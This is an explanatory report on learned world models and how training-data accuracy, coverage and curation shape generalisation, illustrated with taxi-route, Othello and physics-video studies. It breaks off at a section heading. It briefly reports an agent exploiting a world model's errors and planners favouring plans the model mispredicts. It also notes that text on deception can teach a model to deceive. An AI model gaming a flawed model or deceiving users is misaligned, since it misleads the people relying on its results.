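# Data quality, generalisation and harmful learned patterns in world models

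## What are learned world models, and what counts as data quality?

A learned world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an action. A robot can use one to compare several movements before making any of them, and a game-playing program can practise in one instead of in the game itself. Control engineers and researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) have worked with predictive models of this sort for decades. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 works, traces current research to Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), which described networks that learned to imitate two simple games from recorded play.

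The subject also includes large language models. A network that learns to predict text about streets, chess or chemistry may form some internal representation of those things, even though simulating an environment isn't the main goal of its training.

Both kinds of model form their picture of the world largely from training data. Developers put much effort into choosing that data because they expect good data to make a model work better in unfamiliar situations and keep it from learning falsehoods and undesirable behaviour. Whether this expectation is correct depends heavily on how "good" is defined.

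### The parts of a world model

Researchers use the term loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, counts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) keeps the name for models that infer how an environment responds to actions, and sets video generators aside as conceptually different, although Wang and colleagues treat video generation as one of the field's three main routes. The common core is a learned model of how an environment's state changes, which people use to predict, plan or generate. It usually has these parts:

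- An encoder turns an observation, such as a camera frame, into a state: a short list of numbers that should keep whatever matters for prediction. In the car-racing game that Ha and Schmidhuber used, the list had 32 numbers.
- A dynamics model takes a state and an action and gives a probability for each possible next state, written p(next state | state, action). It deals in probabilities because the same action can have several outcomes, and because the observation may leave out something relevant.
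- A decoder turns a state back into an observation, for instance an image. Some designs omit the decoder and predict only the next list of numbers.

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, with a wall at each end. A camera watches the robot, which accepts two commands, left and right. When the camera frame shows the robot on square 3, the encoder reduces the frame to a few numbers that represent "square 3". Given the command "right", the dynamics model assigns a probability of 0.98 to square 4 and spreads the remaining 0.02 over the other squares. The program samples a state from those probabilities, most likely square 4, and the decoder turns that state into an image.

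A rollout is a chain of such predictions in which each predicted state is the starting point for the next. From the predicted square 4, another "right" should give square 5, and a third should give square 5 again because of the wall. The camera supplied only the first frame, and the model generated the rest. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses "trajectory" for a sequence of real interactions and "rollout" for an imagined one. This distinction is useful because only the trajectory contains new information about the environment.

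Even a low error rate per step can make a long rollout unreliable. If every step has an independent 98% chance of being right, a 30-step rollout has only about a 55% chance of being right throughout (0.98 to the power of 30). Planners limit the effect of these errors by replanning after each action. They compare many candidate action sequences in the model, carry out only the first action of the best one, then take a new observation and start over.

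Researchers call a rollout a world-model hallucination when it looks plausible but departs from what the real environment would do. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, link forms of hallucination to particular stages of the process. The encoder and decoder may replace an unfamiliar maze with the walls of a familiar one before the model predicts anything. The dynamics model may produce the same future whatever action it receives. The rollout may also drift into impossible events, such as a ball that jumps back into play after a point in Pong.

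### World models inside language models

A sequence model is a network trained to predict the next item in a sequence, such as the next word fragment, chess move or turn at a junction. An implicit world model is a representation of a domain's states and rules that such a network forms without being trained to output it.

Zhu shows how ordinary next-item prediction can produce a world model. The robot's walk can be written as the sequence "3, right, 4, right, 5". To predict the item after "3, right", a network has to predict the consequence of an action, as a dynamics model does. To predict the item after "3", it has to predict which action the robot takes. The same training objective therefore covers both how the world responds and how agents behave. Ordinary text also mixes the two, since it describes both what people do and what happens next.

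Language models learn most of this material in pretraining, the first and largest training stage, which uses broad data. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, typically through reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on chosen examples. Developers can curate data at either stage, but post-training starts with a model that already has the facts and habits it learned in pretraining.

Most evidence for implicit world models comes from games, where researchers know the true state. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) summarises the best-known case, a small network trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read the board position from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, the network's moves changed to match.

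Showing that such a model is correct is harder. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, set a strict standard for domains with a finite number of states and fixed rules. A sequence model recovers the world if, from every valid state, it can generate all the sequences that the rules allow and no others. A model can predict single moves almost perfectly without meeting this standard. Their example is a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, until the grid is full. A model that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of states because a column is almost never full. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests chess models with an adversary that searches for valid openings after which the model makes an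 illegal move.

### Why both kinds depend on their data

The builder of a conventional simulator writes its rules, but a world model has to infer them from examples. It is trained only to give high probability to the outcomes in its records. The training score is a sum over recorded transitions, so a situation missing from the records contributes nothing to it. The model will still make predictions in that situation, but training hasn't directly corrected them.

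Wang and colleagues also argue that generative world models learn the distribution of visual patterns in their training data, not the invariant laws of physics. This gap becomes harmful once another program optimises against the model. Ha and Schmidhuber found that an agent trained in a world model's simulation of a shooting game learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing, which does not work in the real game.

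### What "quality" runs together

The standard definition of data quality is fitness for use. *Data Quality Assessments* (2026) extends it to uses that nobody has yet thought of, which is awkward for anyone who wants a single score: data can hardly be tailored to a purpose and ready for every other purpose at once. *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* (2026) separates intrinsic quality, above all whether data represents true values, from contextual quality, which depends on the task. For world models it helps to keep the following properties apart:

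- Accuracy is the extent to which records match what really happened or what is really true.
- Coverage is how much of the range of situations and actions that matter appears in the data.
- Relevance is how closely the data bears on the intended use.
- Cleanliness is freedom from noise and duplicates, such as corrupted frames, stray page menus and repeated documents.

The corridor shows how they conflict. Five squares and two commands give ten combinations of state and action. An operator who mostly wants the robot on square 5 records 20 moves. Seventeen are rightward moves from squares 1 to 4, one is a step left from square 3, and one is a push against the right-hand wall. In the last, the robot pushed left against the left-hand wall and stayed on square 1, but a camera fault caused its position to be logged as square 3.

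| Version of the log | Moves | Accurate | Combinations covered | On the direct way to square 5 | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 20 | 95% | 7 of 10 | 85% | 13 |
| Only successful rightward moves kept | 17 | 100% | 4 of 10 | 100% | 13 |
| Duplicates removed | 7 | 86% | 7 of 10 | 57% | 0 |
| Faulty record corrected | 20 | 100% | 7 of 10 | 85% | 13 |
| Three missing combinations added | 23 | 96% | 10 of 10 | 74% | 13 |

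Keeping only the successful moves removes all evidence of the wall from the log. Every remaining record is true and relevant to the task, but a model trained on them has no data from which to learn that the robot will stop at square 5. Removing duplicates has a less obvious drawback, since the one false record now makes up a seventh of the data instead of a twentieth. Correcting the false record doesn't make the data worse on any of these measures, but someone has to know what really happened.

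In work on web text, "quality" often has a narrower meaning. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to train a classifier to distinguish a small set of documents chosen as good from a large mass of ordinary ones, score every ordinary document, and keep the top fraction. The score measures how closely a document resembles the chosen set, so a fluent, well-organised falsehood can score higher than a correct answer in a badly written forum post.

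### Ways to curate data

Curation is any deliberate choice about training data. The main operations are these:

- Filtering deletes documents, tokens or recordings that fail a test, whether the test is a hand-written rule or a classifier's score.
- Removing duplicates keeps one copy of material that occurs many times, exactly or nearly so.
- Reweighting keeps every record but changes how often training draws on it. Hansen and Wang, whose 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of all video frames and whose 20 smallest supplied 0.7%, sampled evenly by task instead of by frame.
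- Relabelling corrects or adds the information attached to a record, such as which action the robot took.
- Rewriting replaces a document with a new version of it. *From Data to Device* (2026), on a small German language model, includes a variant trained on rephrased text.
- Targeted collection records new material to fill a known gap.

Filtering and removing duplicates are the only curation methods that necessarily make the dataset smaller, so a result about deletion cannot be generalised to curation as a whole. Targeted collection, for example, can increase coverage, while filtering can only preserve or reduce it.

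### Kinds of harmful pattern

A harmful learned pattern can be a false rule about the world, dangerous knowledge or an undesirable behaviour, and data can contribute to each differently.

A false rule is a mistaken regularity, such as "pushing left at the left-hand wall moves the robot to square 3". Inaccurate records can cause one, and so can accurate records with gaps, as in the log without a wall. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implicit in networks trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, they found streets with impossible orientations, even though nearly all the next turns the networks predicted were valid.

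Dangerous knowledge is correct information that would help someone cause serious harm, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily. A model may well learn more of it from a carefully checked scientific corpus than from a sloppy one, so a developer who wants to keep it out of the training data has to filter by subject, not general quality.

An undesirable behaviour, such as insulting or deceiving users, is something a model does, so it is neither true nor false. Text that depicts such behaviour may accurately record how people act, and a model trained without it may be worse at predicting or recognising that conduct. The overlap Zhu describes between predicting the world and predicting actions makes this case difficult, because the same passage can teach a model both what deception looks like and how to deceive.

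### What would count as evidence

The first part of the claim under test is that carefully curated, high-quality data makes a world model work better out of distribution, meaning in situations that differ from those in its training data. The cleanest evidence would come from training two models with the same design and training budget, one on curated data and one on the original data, and finding that the curated one does better in settings absent from both datasets. A gain only in settings that resemble the curated data would be much weaker evidence. It would count against the claim if the gain disappeared with longer training or a larger model, or if recordings that looked poor helped. The choice of test also matters because, as Zhu notes, a model can predict observations accurately and still miss what is most relevant to choosing an action.

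The second part is that such data keeps a model from learning harmful patterns. This would be supported if the model lacked the false rule, the knowledge or the behaviour under varied tests, and did not readily regain it from a little further training or from documents supplied at the time of use. It would be undermined if a pattern survived the removal of its apparent source, or if the curation itself introduced one by leaving a gap in the data. Comparisons made straight after pretraining also need repeating after post-training, which may erase or enlarge the difference between the two models.

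## Why does training data decide what a model does in new situations?

Developers train a model on one distribution of situations, P, and then use it on another, Q. A situation x has probability p(x) in training and q(x) in use. For a world model, a situation is a state together with an action, such as the state "square 5" with the action "right". A model with a low average error under P can still err often under Q, because the situations it handles badly may be more common in Q.

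### How much the error can rise

Let loss(x) stand for the model's average error in situation x, a number that is never negative. The expected error in use is the sum of q(x) × loss(x) over all situations. Multiplying and dividing each term by p(x) turns it into p(x) × [q(x)/p(x)] × loss(x). Replacing every ratio with the largest one can only make the sum bigger, which gives a bound:

expected error under Q ≤ (largest value of q(x)/p(x)) × expected error under P

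If no situation is more than three times as common in use as in training, the error can at most triple.

The bound holds under covariate shift, where the mix of situations changes but the environment's response to each one stays the same. It also requires P to include every situation that occurs in Q, a condition that Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) call sufficient support in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. Where p(x) is zero and q(x) is not, the ratio has no finite value. The error under P also has no term for that situation, so it is the same whether the model is always right there or always wrong. The bound therefore doesn't limit the model's error in situations absent from P.

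An invented example shows how this affects filtering. In a robot's log, 99% of the records show movement across open floor (situation A) and 1% show the robot squeezing past an obstacle (situation B). The model errs 1% of the time in A and 30% of the time in B, so its average error on data like its training data is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 30% = 1.29%. If a planner uses the model on a route that visits A and B equally often, the average error rises to 15.5%. (The largest ratio of route frequency to training frequency is 0.5/0.01 = 50, so the upper bound on the error is 50 × 1.29% = 64.5%.) If errors are independent, the chance of a ten-step rollout without any error falls from about 88% to about 19%.

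Now suppose a developer deletes B as "low quality" because its recordings are few and jerky. The model's error in B then rises to 50%.

| Training data | Error on a test set filtered the same way | Error in use | Ten-step rollouts in use with no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.29% | 15.5% | 19% |
| A only | 1.00% | 25.5% | 5% |

The test score improves only because the filter removed the hard cases from the test. The model is no better in A than before, and it is worse in B.

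A developer who knows Q can correct for the imbalance by importance weighting, which counts each record q(x)/p(x) times. In a log of 10,000 records, the 100 from B would carry half the total weight, so a few odd records could strongly affect the result. Johansson and colleagues point out that such estimates have high variance when P gives some situations very little probability, and that the method doesn't apply when P gives them none. The ratio is also often unknown. Much existing work assumes it is either bounded or known exactly, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026).

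### What fills the gap when data is missing

A model's predictions about situations missing from its training data may happen to be right, but the data may not show whether they are. In an example from Johansson and colleagues, points lie in a square, and the correct label is "positive" in the upper half and "negative" in the lower half. All the training points fall in the upper-left and lower-right quarters, so "positive means upper" and "positive means left" both fit them perfectly. When the model is used, all the points fall in the other two quarters, where the first rule is always right and the second is always wrong. More training points from the same two quarters as before would not help to choose between the rules.

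When several rules fit the training data, something else has to determine which one the model learns, such as the network's design or the training method's preference for some rules over others. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) makes a strong claim that this qualifies. It holds that the diversity of physical experience in the training data limits how well a model can generalise, and that architecture and computing power affect only how efficiently the model approaches that limit. The paper states this as a premise and does not test it. In the square example, a network built to use only height would learn the right rule from the same points. But its designer would have to know beforehand that height was what mattered, and nobody can list everything that matters in a kitchen or on a motorway.

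The concentrability coefficient is reinforcement learning's version of the density ratio for agents that learn from a fixed log. It compares how often the best policy (rule for choosing actions) would reach each combination of state and action with how often the log contains it, and takes the largest ratio. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a proof by Rashidinejad and colleagues that an agent can learn a near-optimal policy from a log when the coefficient is finite, and that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to it. When the coefficient is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better policy than the one that produced the log.

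The amount of coverage a model needs therefore depends on its use. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a coefficient close to 1 indicates near-expert data, which may be narrow and still contain everything the best policy needs. A guarantee for every possible policy requires adequate coverage of all combinations of state and action. A world model that has to evaluate whatever a planner proposes needs something closer to this full coverage. Developers can't calculate the coefficient exactly because it depends on the best policy, which they don't yet know. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes approximate substitutes.

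### How errors grow in a rollout

The ten-step figures above assume that errors at different steps are independent. If half of all rollouts stayed entirely in A and half entirely in B, the average error per step would still be 15.5%, but about 47% of rollouts would be error-free instead of 19%. Real errors can also compound, with earlier errors making later ones more likely. *SkyJEPA* (2026), on world models for quadrotor drones, explains that each prediction starts from a state that earlier mistakes have shifted away from the true path.

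*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives the standard bound for states that vary continuously, such as positions. Let ε be the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct state. Let L be the most by which one step of the model can multiply the distance between two starting states. After each step, the accumulated error is at most L times its previous size, plus a new ε. Over K steps the total is at most

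ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(K−1))

If ε is 1 centimetre, the limit after ten steps is just under 2 centimetres when L is 0.5, 10 centimetres when L is 1, and about 113 centimetres when L is 1.5. Small differences in a ball's starting position fade if it is rolling into a bowl, as when L is 0.5, but grow if it is balanced on a ridge, as when L is 1.5.

The calculation assumes that ε stays valid everywhere the rollout goes. Coverage matters because a small mistake may carry the rollout out of A and into B, where the one-step error is far larger. Hansen and Wang found that hallucinations were concentrated in regions that the training data covered thinly.

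A planner can make matters worse by searching for the plan with the best predicted result. Among thousands of candidates, some look good only because the model is wrong about them, and the search favours those. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this model exploitation. The distribution the model is used on, Q, therefore depends partly on the model's own mistakes, and a test on data from the training distribution, P, can miss the problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) cites research finding that one-step prediction accuracy need not correlate with how well the resulting controller performs. Common remedies are to keep rollouts short and to train several models, treating disagreement between them as a warning that they are extrapolating.

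The term "compounding error" also doesn't specify which part of the prediction is wrong. *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (2026) distinguishes kinematics, the positions and speeds of objects over time, from dynamics, how mass, friction and contact affect their motion. A model could continue a smooth path convincingly and still be wrong about what happens when two objects touch. Training it on more recordings of free movement would probably do little to correct that error.

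### Unusual inputs and wrong outcomes

A record can look bad because its situation is unusual or because its outcome is wrong. A dim, jerky recording of the robot squeezing past an obstacle is unusual, but it shows what happened. Including it gives some probability to a situation that P would otherwise lack, which lowers the largest ratio q(x)/p(x). A clear recording with the wrong final position changes the outcome that the model learns for that situation, which breaks the bound's assumption that the environment responds the same way in training and in use.

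Adding more data doesn't correct an error if the new data has the same fault. If a fifth of the records for "square 1, left" end in square 3 because of a camera fault, the model gets its best training score by giving square 3 a probability of 20%. With ten times as many records and the same share of faulty ones, the model would only learn that figure more precisely.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, draw this distinction for language models. They hypothesise that such models tolerate shifts in the input well and that wrong answers do the damage. Their example is a model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough to learn it. (In a brief check of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, they found few passages that contradicted known answers.)

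They also work out when a filter helps, using a simplified model that answers a question in proportion to the answers in similar training examples. Suppose that 100 equally similar passages name a capital for France, 80 of them Paris and 20 Copenhagen. The model gives Paris a probability of 80%. Filters can then have quite different effects:

- A filter that keeps 90% of the true passages and 30% of the false ones leaves 72 and 6. The probability of Paris rises to about 92%.
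- A filter that prefers polished prose keeps 50% of the true passages and 75% of the false ones, because many of the true ones come from untidy forum posts. That leaves 40 and 15, and the probability of Paris falls to about 73%.

In this model, filtering helps only if it removes a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones, however clean the remaining text looks. An aggressive filter that deletes nearly everything similar to the question can make the answer worse, because hardly any true passages remain.

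But unusual inputs can sometimes do harm. In another simplified model, Mohri and colleagues train a linear predictor on several tasks whose inputs don't overlap. With enough capacity, it learns every task as well as possible, but with too little, it loses accuracy on some tasks. A small world model might therefore do better in A without B. It can also be hard to tell whether an outcome is wrong. A record in which the robot receives "right" on square 3 and stays there could be a logging fault, or it could be accurate evidence that the wheels slipped on a wet floor.

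### Why observation can leave causes undetermined

Even accurate data with many examples of every ordinary situation may not show what causes what. Suppose a fixed camera takes 100 still photographs of a warehouse door and a warning light. The door is open and the light is on in 45 of them, and the door is shut and the light is off in another 45. Of the remaining ten, five show an open door with the light off and five show a shut door with the light on. The door's sensor might control the light, or the light might be a signal that makes the door open. Both explanations predict the same proportions, so even a million more photographs would not show which is correct.

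The two cases differ once somebody switches the light off by hand. Such a change from outside is called an intervention. If the door controls the light, the door will still be open half the time, but if the light controls the door, the door will be open only 10% of the time.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent able to cope with enough interventions must have learned which causes operate. They describe the environment as a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects. The agent sees some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a score. It also learns which intervention has taken place, but gets no practice under the new conditions. Its regret is the difference between its expected score and that of the best possible decision rule. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

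- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its score. Guessing whether the door is open qualifies, but opening the door does not.
- The best decision rule depends on the environment, so that at least some changes require the agent to act differently.

Given these assumptions, if an agent decides optimally under every mixture of simple interventions, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the arrows and probabilities for everything that influences the score. This holds in almost all environments, and the only exceptions are finely balanced cases. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is provably enough to choose low-regret decisions.

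The proof uses the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose that a robot must guess whether a warehouse door is open without seeing it. It knows that somebody has either forced the door shut, with probability m, or switched the light on. If the light controls the door, the chance that the door is open is (1 − m) × 0.9, and the best guess changes from "open" to "shut" when m passes about 44%. If the door controls the light, the chance is (1 − m) × 0.5, and "shut" is the better guess for any m above zero. An observer can therefore tell from an optimal robot's guesses whether the light controls the door or the door controls the light.

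The assumption that an agent's decisions don't change its environment excludes most planning, where actions are meant to do exactly that. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions change the environment, including agents that see only part of its state. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) raises a different limitation, that these proofs assume the agent is told which task or environment it faces. Richens and Everitt had already argued that adapting to an unknown change is harder than adapting to a known one, so it requires at least the same knowledge.

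Their theorem does not establish how an agent could acquire this knowledge, how much data it would need, or whether ordinary training would find the causal model even in suitable data. It does imply that if the training data and the learner's built-in assumptions don't determine the causes, no training method can guarantee low regret across all these interventions. Recordings of a robot's own actions help, because acting is a form of intervention, but they show only the effects of the actions it tried. In the warehouse, ten trials with the light switched off would be more useful than any number of extra photographs, because one account predicts an open door in about five of those trials and the other predicts it in about one.

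## Do models learn the rules of a world better from expert data or varied data?

Logs of expert behaviour contain few mistakes and little wasted motion, but they omit most of what could have happened. Researchers have compared them with aimless but varied logs in domains whose rules are fully known, so they can check what a trained model has learned about the world against the actual rules. Both kinds of log are accurate, but the expert logs are more relevant to the task and the varied logs have better coverage.

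### Three sets of routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues used records of New York taxi rides from early 2014. They represented Manhattan as a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and wrote each trip as a starting point, a destination, a compass direction for each step and an end marker. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next item in these sequences, without including the map in the training data.

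They generated the routes in three ways:

- Shortest paths follow the shortest route between the pickup and drop-off points of a real ride.
- Noisy shortest paths do the same after random delays, like those from traffic, have changed which route is best. The researchers drew 50 sets of delays, so one ride could yield many routes.
- Random walks start at a random intersection and take between 3 and 100 random legal steps. The "destination" is wherever the walk happens to end.

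All three models did well on the usual tests. For pairs of start and destination absent from training, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. Nearly all of the models' top-ranked next turns were legal. The researchers could also read the taxi's current intersection from the networks' internal activity in more than 90% of cases.

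### Comparing what can follow two routes

Testing single turns can miss large errors, as the game with 1,000-disk columns showed, so Vafa and colleagues compared the longer sequences a model allows after two different routes.

Suppose two taxis leave the same corner for the same destination. One goes east and then north, while the other goes north and then east, and both reach the same intersection. From there, any sequence of turns that is legal for one taxi is legal for the other. The compression test checks whether the model treats the two routes alike. It draws 30 complete continuations from the model after the first route, then checks whether the model gives every turn in them a probability above 1% after the second. If any turn falls at or below that threshold, the pair fails. Compression precision is the average share of pairs that pass.

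Now suppose that a third taxi with the same destination is at intersection D. A driver can go north from both C and D, so the next turn alone doesn't distinguish them. But after going north from C the driver can turn east, and after going north from D there is no street to the east. The sequence "north, east" therefore separates the two places. The distinction test looks for sequences like this:

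- Distinction recall is the share of the true separating sequences that the model allows from C and rejects from D.
- Distinction precision is the share of the sequences separating C from D in the model that also separate them on the real map.

The researchers also ran a practical test with detours. While a model generated a route, their program sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a way to reach the destination.

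| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Training tokens (items in the sequences) | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Model parameters | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Next turn legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
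| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Routes valid with 1% detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Routes valid with 10% detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Routes valid with 75% detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, only 69% of routes stayed valid. Shortest-path training routes average about 38 steps, and about 68% of routes that long would contain no detour. One detour was therefore probably enough to invalidate most of the routes that had one.

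The random-walk model's compression score of 0.50 may also make the model look worse than it is, because the test is very strict. For each pair, the test checks 30 continuations of 40 turns, or 1,200 turns in total. If disagreements were independent, a model that disagreed on only one turn in 1,700 would fail about half of all pairs. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, the same model passed every pair.

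The model's errors still weren't random. The researchers randomly corrupted correct routes at the model's own error rate and reconstructed a map from them. That map was much closer to the real Manhattan than the one reconstructed from the model's routes.

The models rank in the same order when the threshold is lowered from 1% to 0.01%. At 0.01%, the shortest-path model scores 0.36 on compression and 0.29 on distinction recall, against 0.79 and 0.97 for the random-walk model. This check matters because the 1% threshold could put the expert-trained models at a disadvantage. Efficient routes contain no wasteful turns, so a model trained on them may give a legal but wasteful turn a probability of 0.5%, which the test would count as forbidden at the 1% threshold. The detour test also avoids this problem because it measures only whether the finished route is valid.

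### Variety or volume?

The random-walk data has about 39 times as many tokens as the shortest-path data, and the shortest-path model is much smaller. (Vafa and colleagues trained models of both sizes on each dataset and kept the one that predicted held-out routes best.) Either difference could explain part of the result.

The noisy-path model makes both explanations less likely. It has 1.5 billion parameters, the same as the random-walk model, and it went through its data five times instead of once, so it processed more tokens in training (about 8.4 billion against 4.7 billion). It also had 14 times as much data and 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-path model. Yet its distinction recall was only 0.24, compared with 0.20 for the shortest-path model, and its compression and resistance to detours were slightly worse.

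Even the smallest dataset contains enough steps to cross every street on the map about 11,000 times, though the steps are unevenly spread across streets. It lacks turns that lead away from the destination, and more data from efficient routes would not add them.

The case isn't complete, because the random walks still contain 2.8 times as many distinct tokens as the noisy paths. Vafa and colleagues didn't run the obvious control, which is to train a model on random walks cut down to 1.7 billion tokens, or to 120 million.

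The tests also resemble the random-walk model's training data, but not the data used to train the other two. In the compression and distinction tests, the routes leading to each intersection are random walks, and random detours produce similar wandering. The comparison is still fair for anyone who needs a model to handle wandering routes, but it doesn't show that varied data improves performance in every new situation.

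Another result in the same paper suggests a smaller advantage for random-walk data. When the researchers asked for routes between randomly chosen intersections, without detours, about 80% of the random-walk model's routes were valid, against 75% for the shortest-path model and 65% for the noisy-path model. The random-walk model's routes also had about 60% more steps in total than the shortest-path model's, so the expert data would be better for producing efficient routes for ordinary trips.

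### Expert and random games of Othello

A second comparison, using the game Othello, had a similar result. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and every move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained one network on games from human championships and another on games of random legal moves. They described the choice as one between data quality and quantity. The championship set had about 140,000 games, 80% of which were used for training, and the random set had 20 million.

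The network trained on championship games ranked an illegal move first 5.17% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the one trained on random games and 93.29% for an untrained one. Li and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict the board state from the networks' internal activity. At the best layer, the error per square was 9.4% for the championship network, 1.7% for the random-game network and about 25% for an untrained one, so the championship network had learned a partial representation of the board.

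Vafa and colleagues ran their own tests on the same two networks:

| | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Games valid with no replaced moves | 100% | 100% |
| Games valid with 1% of moves replaced at random | 66% | 99% |
| Games valid with 10% of moves replaced at random | 5% | 97% |

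The way the random games were made helps to explain this. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) points out that each move in them was chosen at random from the legal moves, all equally likely. In a position with ten legal moves, each has a 10% chance of appearing and an illegal move has none. In championship games, a legal but terrible move may be almost as rare as an illegal one, so the records contain little evidence of which of the two is legal.

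The difference in dataset size is a more serious problem for Othello than for Manhattan. The random training set is almost 180 times larger, and games in both sets last about 60 moves on average, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). Training a network on 112,000 random games would show how much of the difference in results comes from variety, but neither Li and colleagues nor Vafa and colleagues report doing this.

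Li and colleagues ran a test that kept the volume of data fixed. Othello has four possible opening moves, and they built another set of 20 million random games that left out every game beginning with one particular opening. This removed a quarter of all possible sequences of play. A network trained on this set still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on games that included the missing opening. Some of the board positions that follow that opening can also arise from other openings, so the training set didn't exclude all of them. Even so, a model can apparently learn the rules without seeing many particular situations if the rest of its data shows the same rules applied in enough different positions.

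### Physical laws from video

Physical motion is harder to cover because speeds and sizes vary continuously. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested video generators on simulated scenes of flat coloured shapes. The simulator followed the laws of mechanics exactly, so the training videos contained no physical errors.

In the simplest scene, a ball moves sideways at constant speed, and the model generates the rest of a 32-frame video from the first three frames. With 3 million training videos, the largest model tested in all the simple scenes had an average velocity error of 0.012 for speeds and sizes within the training range, barely above the measurement error of 0.010. Outside that range, its error was 0.427. A medium-sized model also failed to learn the general rule that the ball keeps its speed, and more clean data from the same range didn't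 reliably help. Its error outside the range was 0.433 with 30,000 training videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

The results were better when the new situations combined familiar elements. Kang and colleagues used eight types of object, such as balls, bars and jars, and put four of them in each scene with a red ball, which gives 70 possible combinations. They trained models on 6, 30 or 60 combinations, tested them on ten others, and asked people to mark videos that looked physically impossible.

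| Combinations in training | Training videos | Impossible videos, trained combinations | Impossible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

A test on familiar combinations would have missed nearly all of this improvement. The amount of data grew along with its variety, since each combination contributed 100,000 videos. Every model ran for a million steps with the same number of videos per step, so the six-combination model was trained on each video five times as often as the 30-combination model and ten times as often as the 60-combination model. Model size also mattered, and a smaller model trained on all 60 combinations produced impossible videos in 24% of new cases.

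Another experiment kept the number of videos at 200,000 and varied only the range of speeds. When the training videos showed slow and fast balls but nothing in between, the model tended to speed up or slow down a medium-speed ball until it moved like one of those two groups. When the gap was narrowed, or partly filled without increasing the total number of videos, the model produced correct motion for most of the missing speeds. This is cleaner evidence for coverage than the Manhattan or Othello comparison because the amount of data stayed the same. In scenes with colliding balls, errors were small for missing speeds surrounded by training examples and large for speeds outside them.

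The wrong kind of variety could also lead a model to learn a false rule. Kang and colleagues trained one model on videos of fast balls moving from left to right, and another on the same videos plus their mirror images. They then gave each model a slow ball, which neither dataset contained. The second model sometimes made the ball reverse direction, which the first never did. The mirrored videos were physically accurate, but they added a new direction of motion and no slow speeds. Kang and colleagues conclude that such models imitate the closest training example instead of applying a general law.

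The "closest" training example can be one that matches in colour but not in shape. A model trained only on red balls and blue squares turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares in all 1,400 test cases, keeping the colour and changing the shape. But colour doesn't always take priority. The project page, *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, describes a variant with a blue ball and a red ring, in which the ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring.

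These models were small by current standards, with at most 456 million parameters, and they trained only on simulated shapes. Later tests of larger systems still find physical errors. *Wow, wo, val! A Comprehensive Embodied World Model Evaluation Turing Test* (2026) scored video models intended for robots. The best score for physical consistency was 68.02, while the score for planning over long sequences was only 17.27. The researchers also converted generated videos into actions for a real robot. Most models had a success rate near zero, but one, WoW, reached 40.74%. Because the test compares finished systems trained on different data, it can't show whether more varied training data would have fixed the errors.

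A correct result from a commercial video generator can be hard to interpret. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes that an apple in a generated video may fall because the model represents gravity, or because the text prompt described a falling apple. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their main models only video frames.

### How much depends on the training objective

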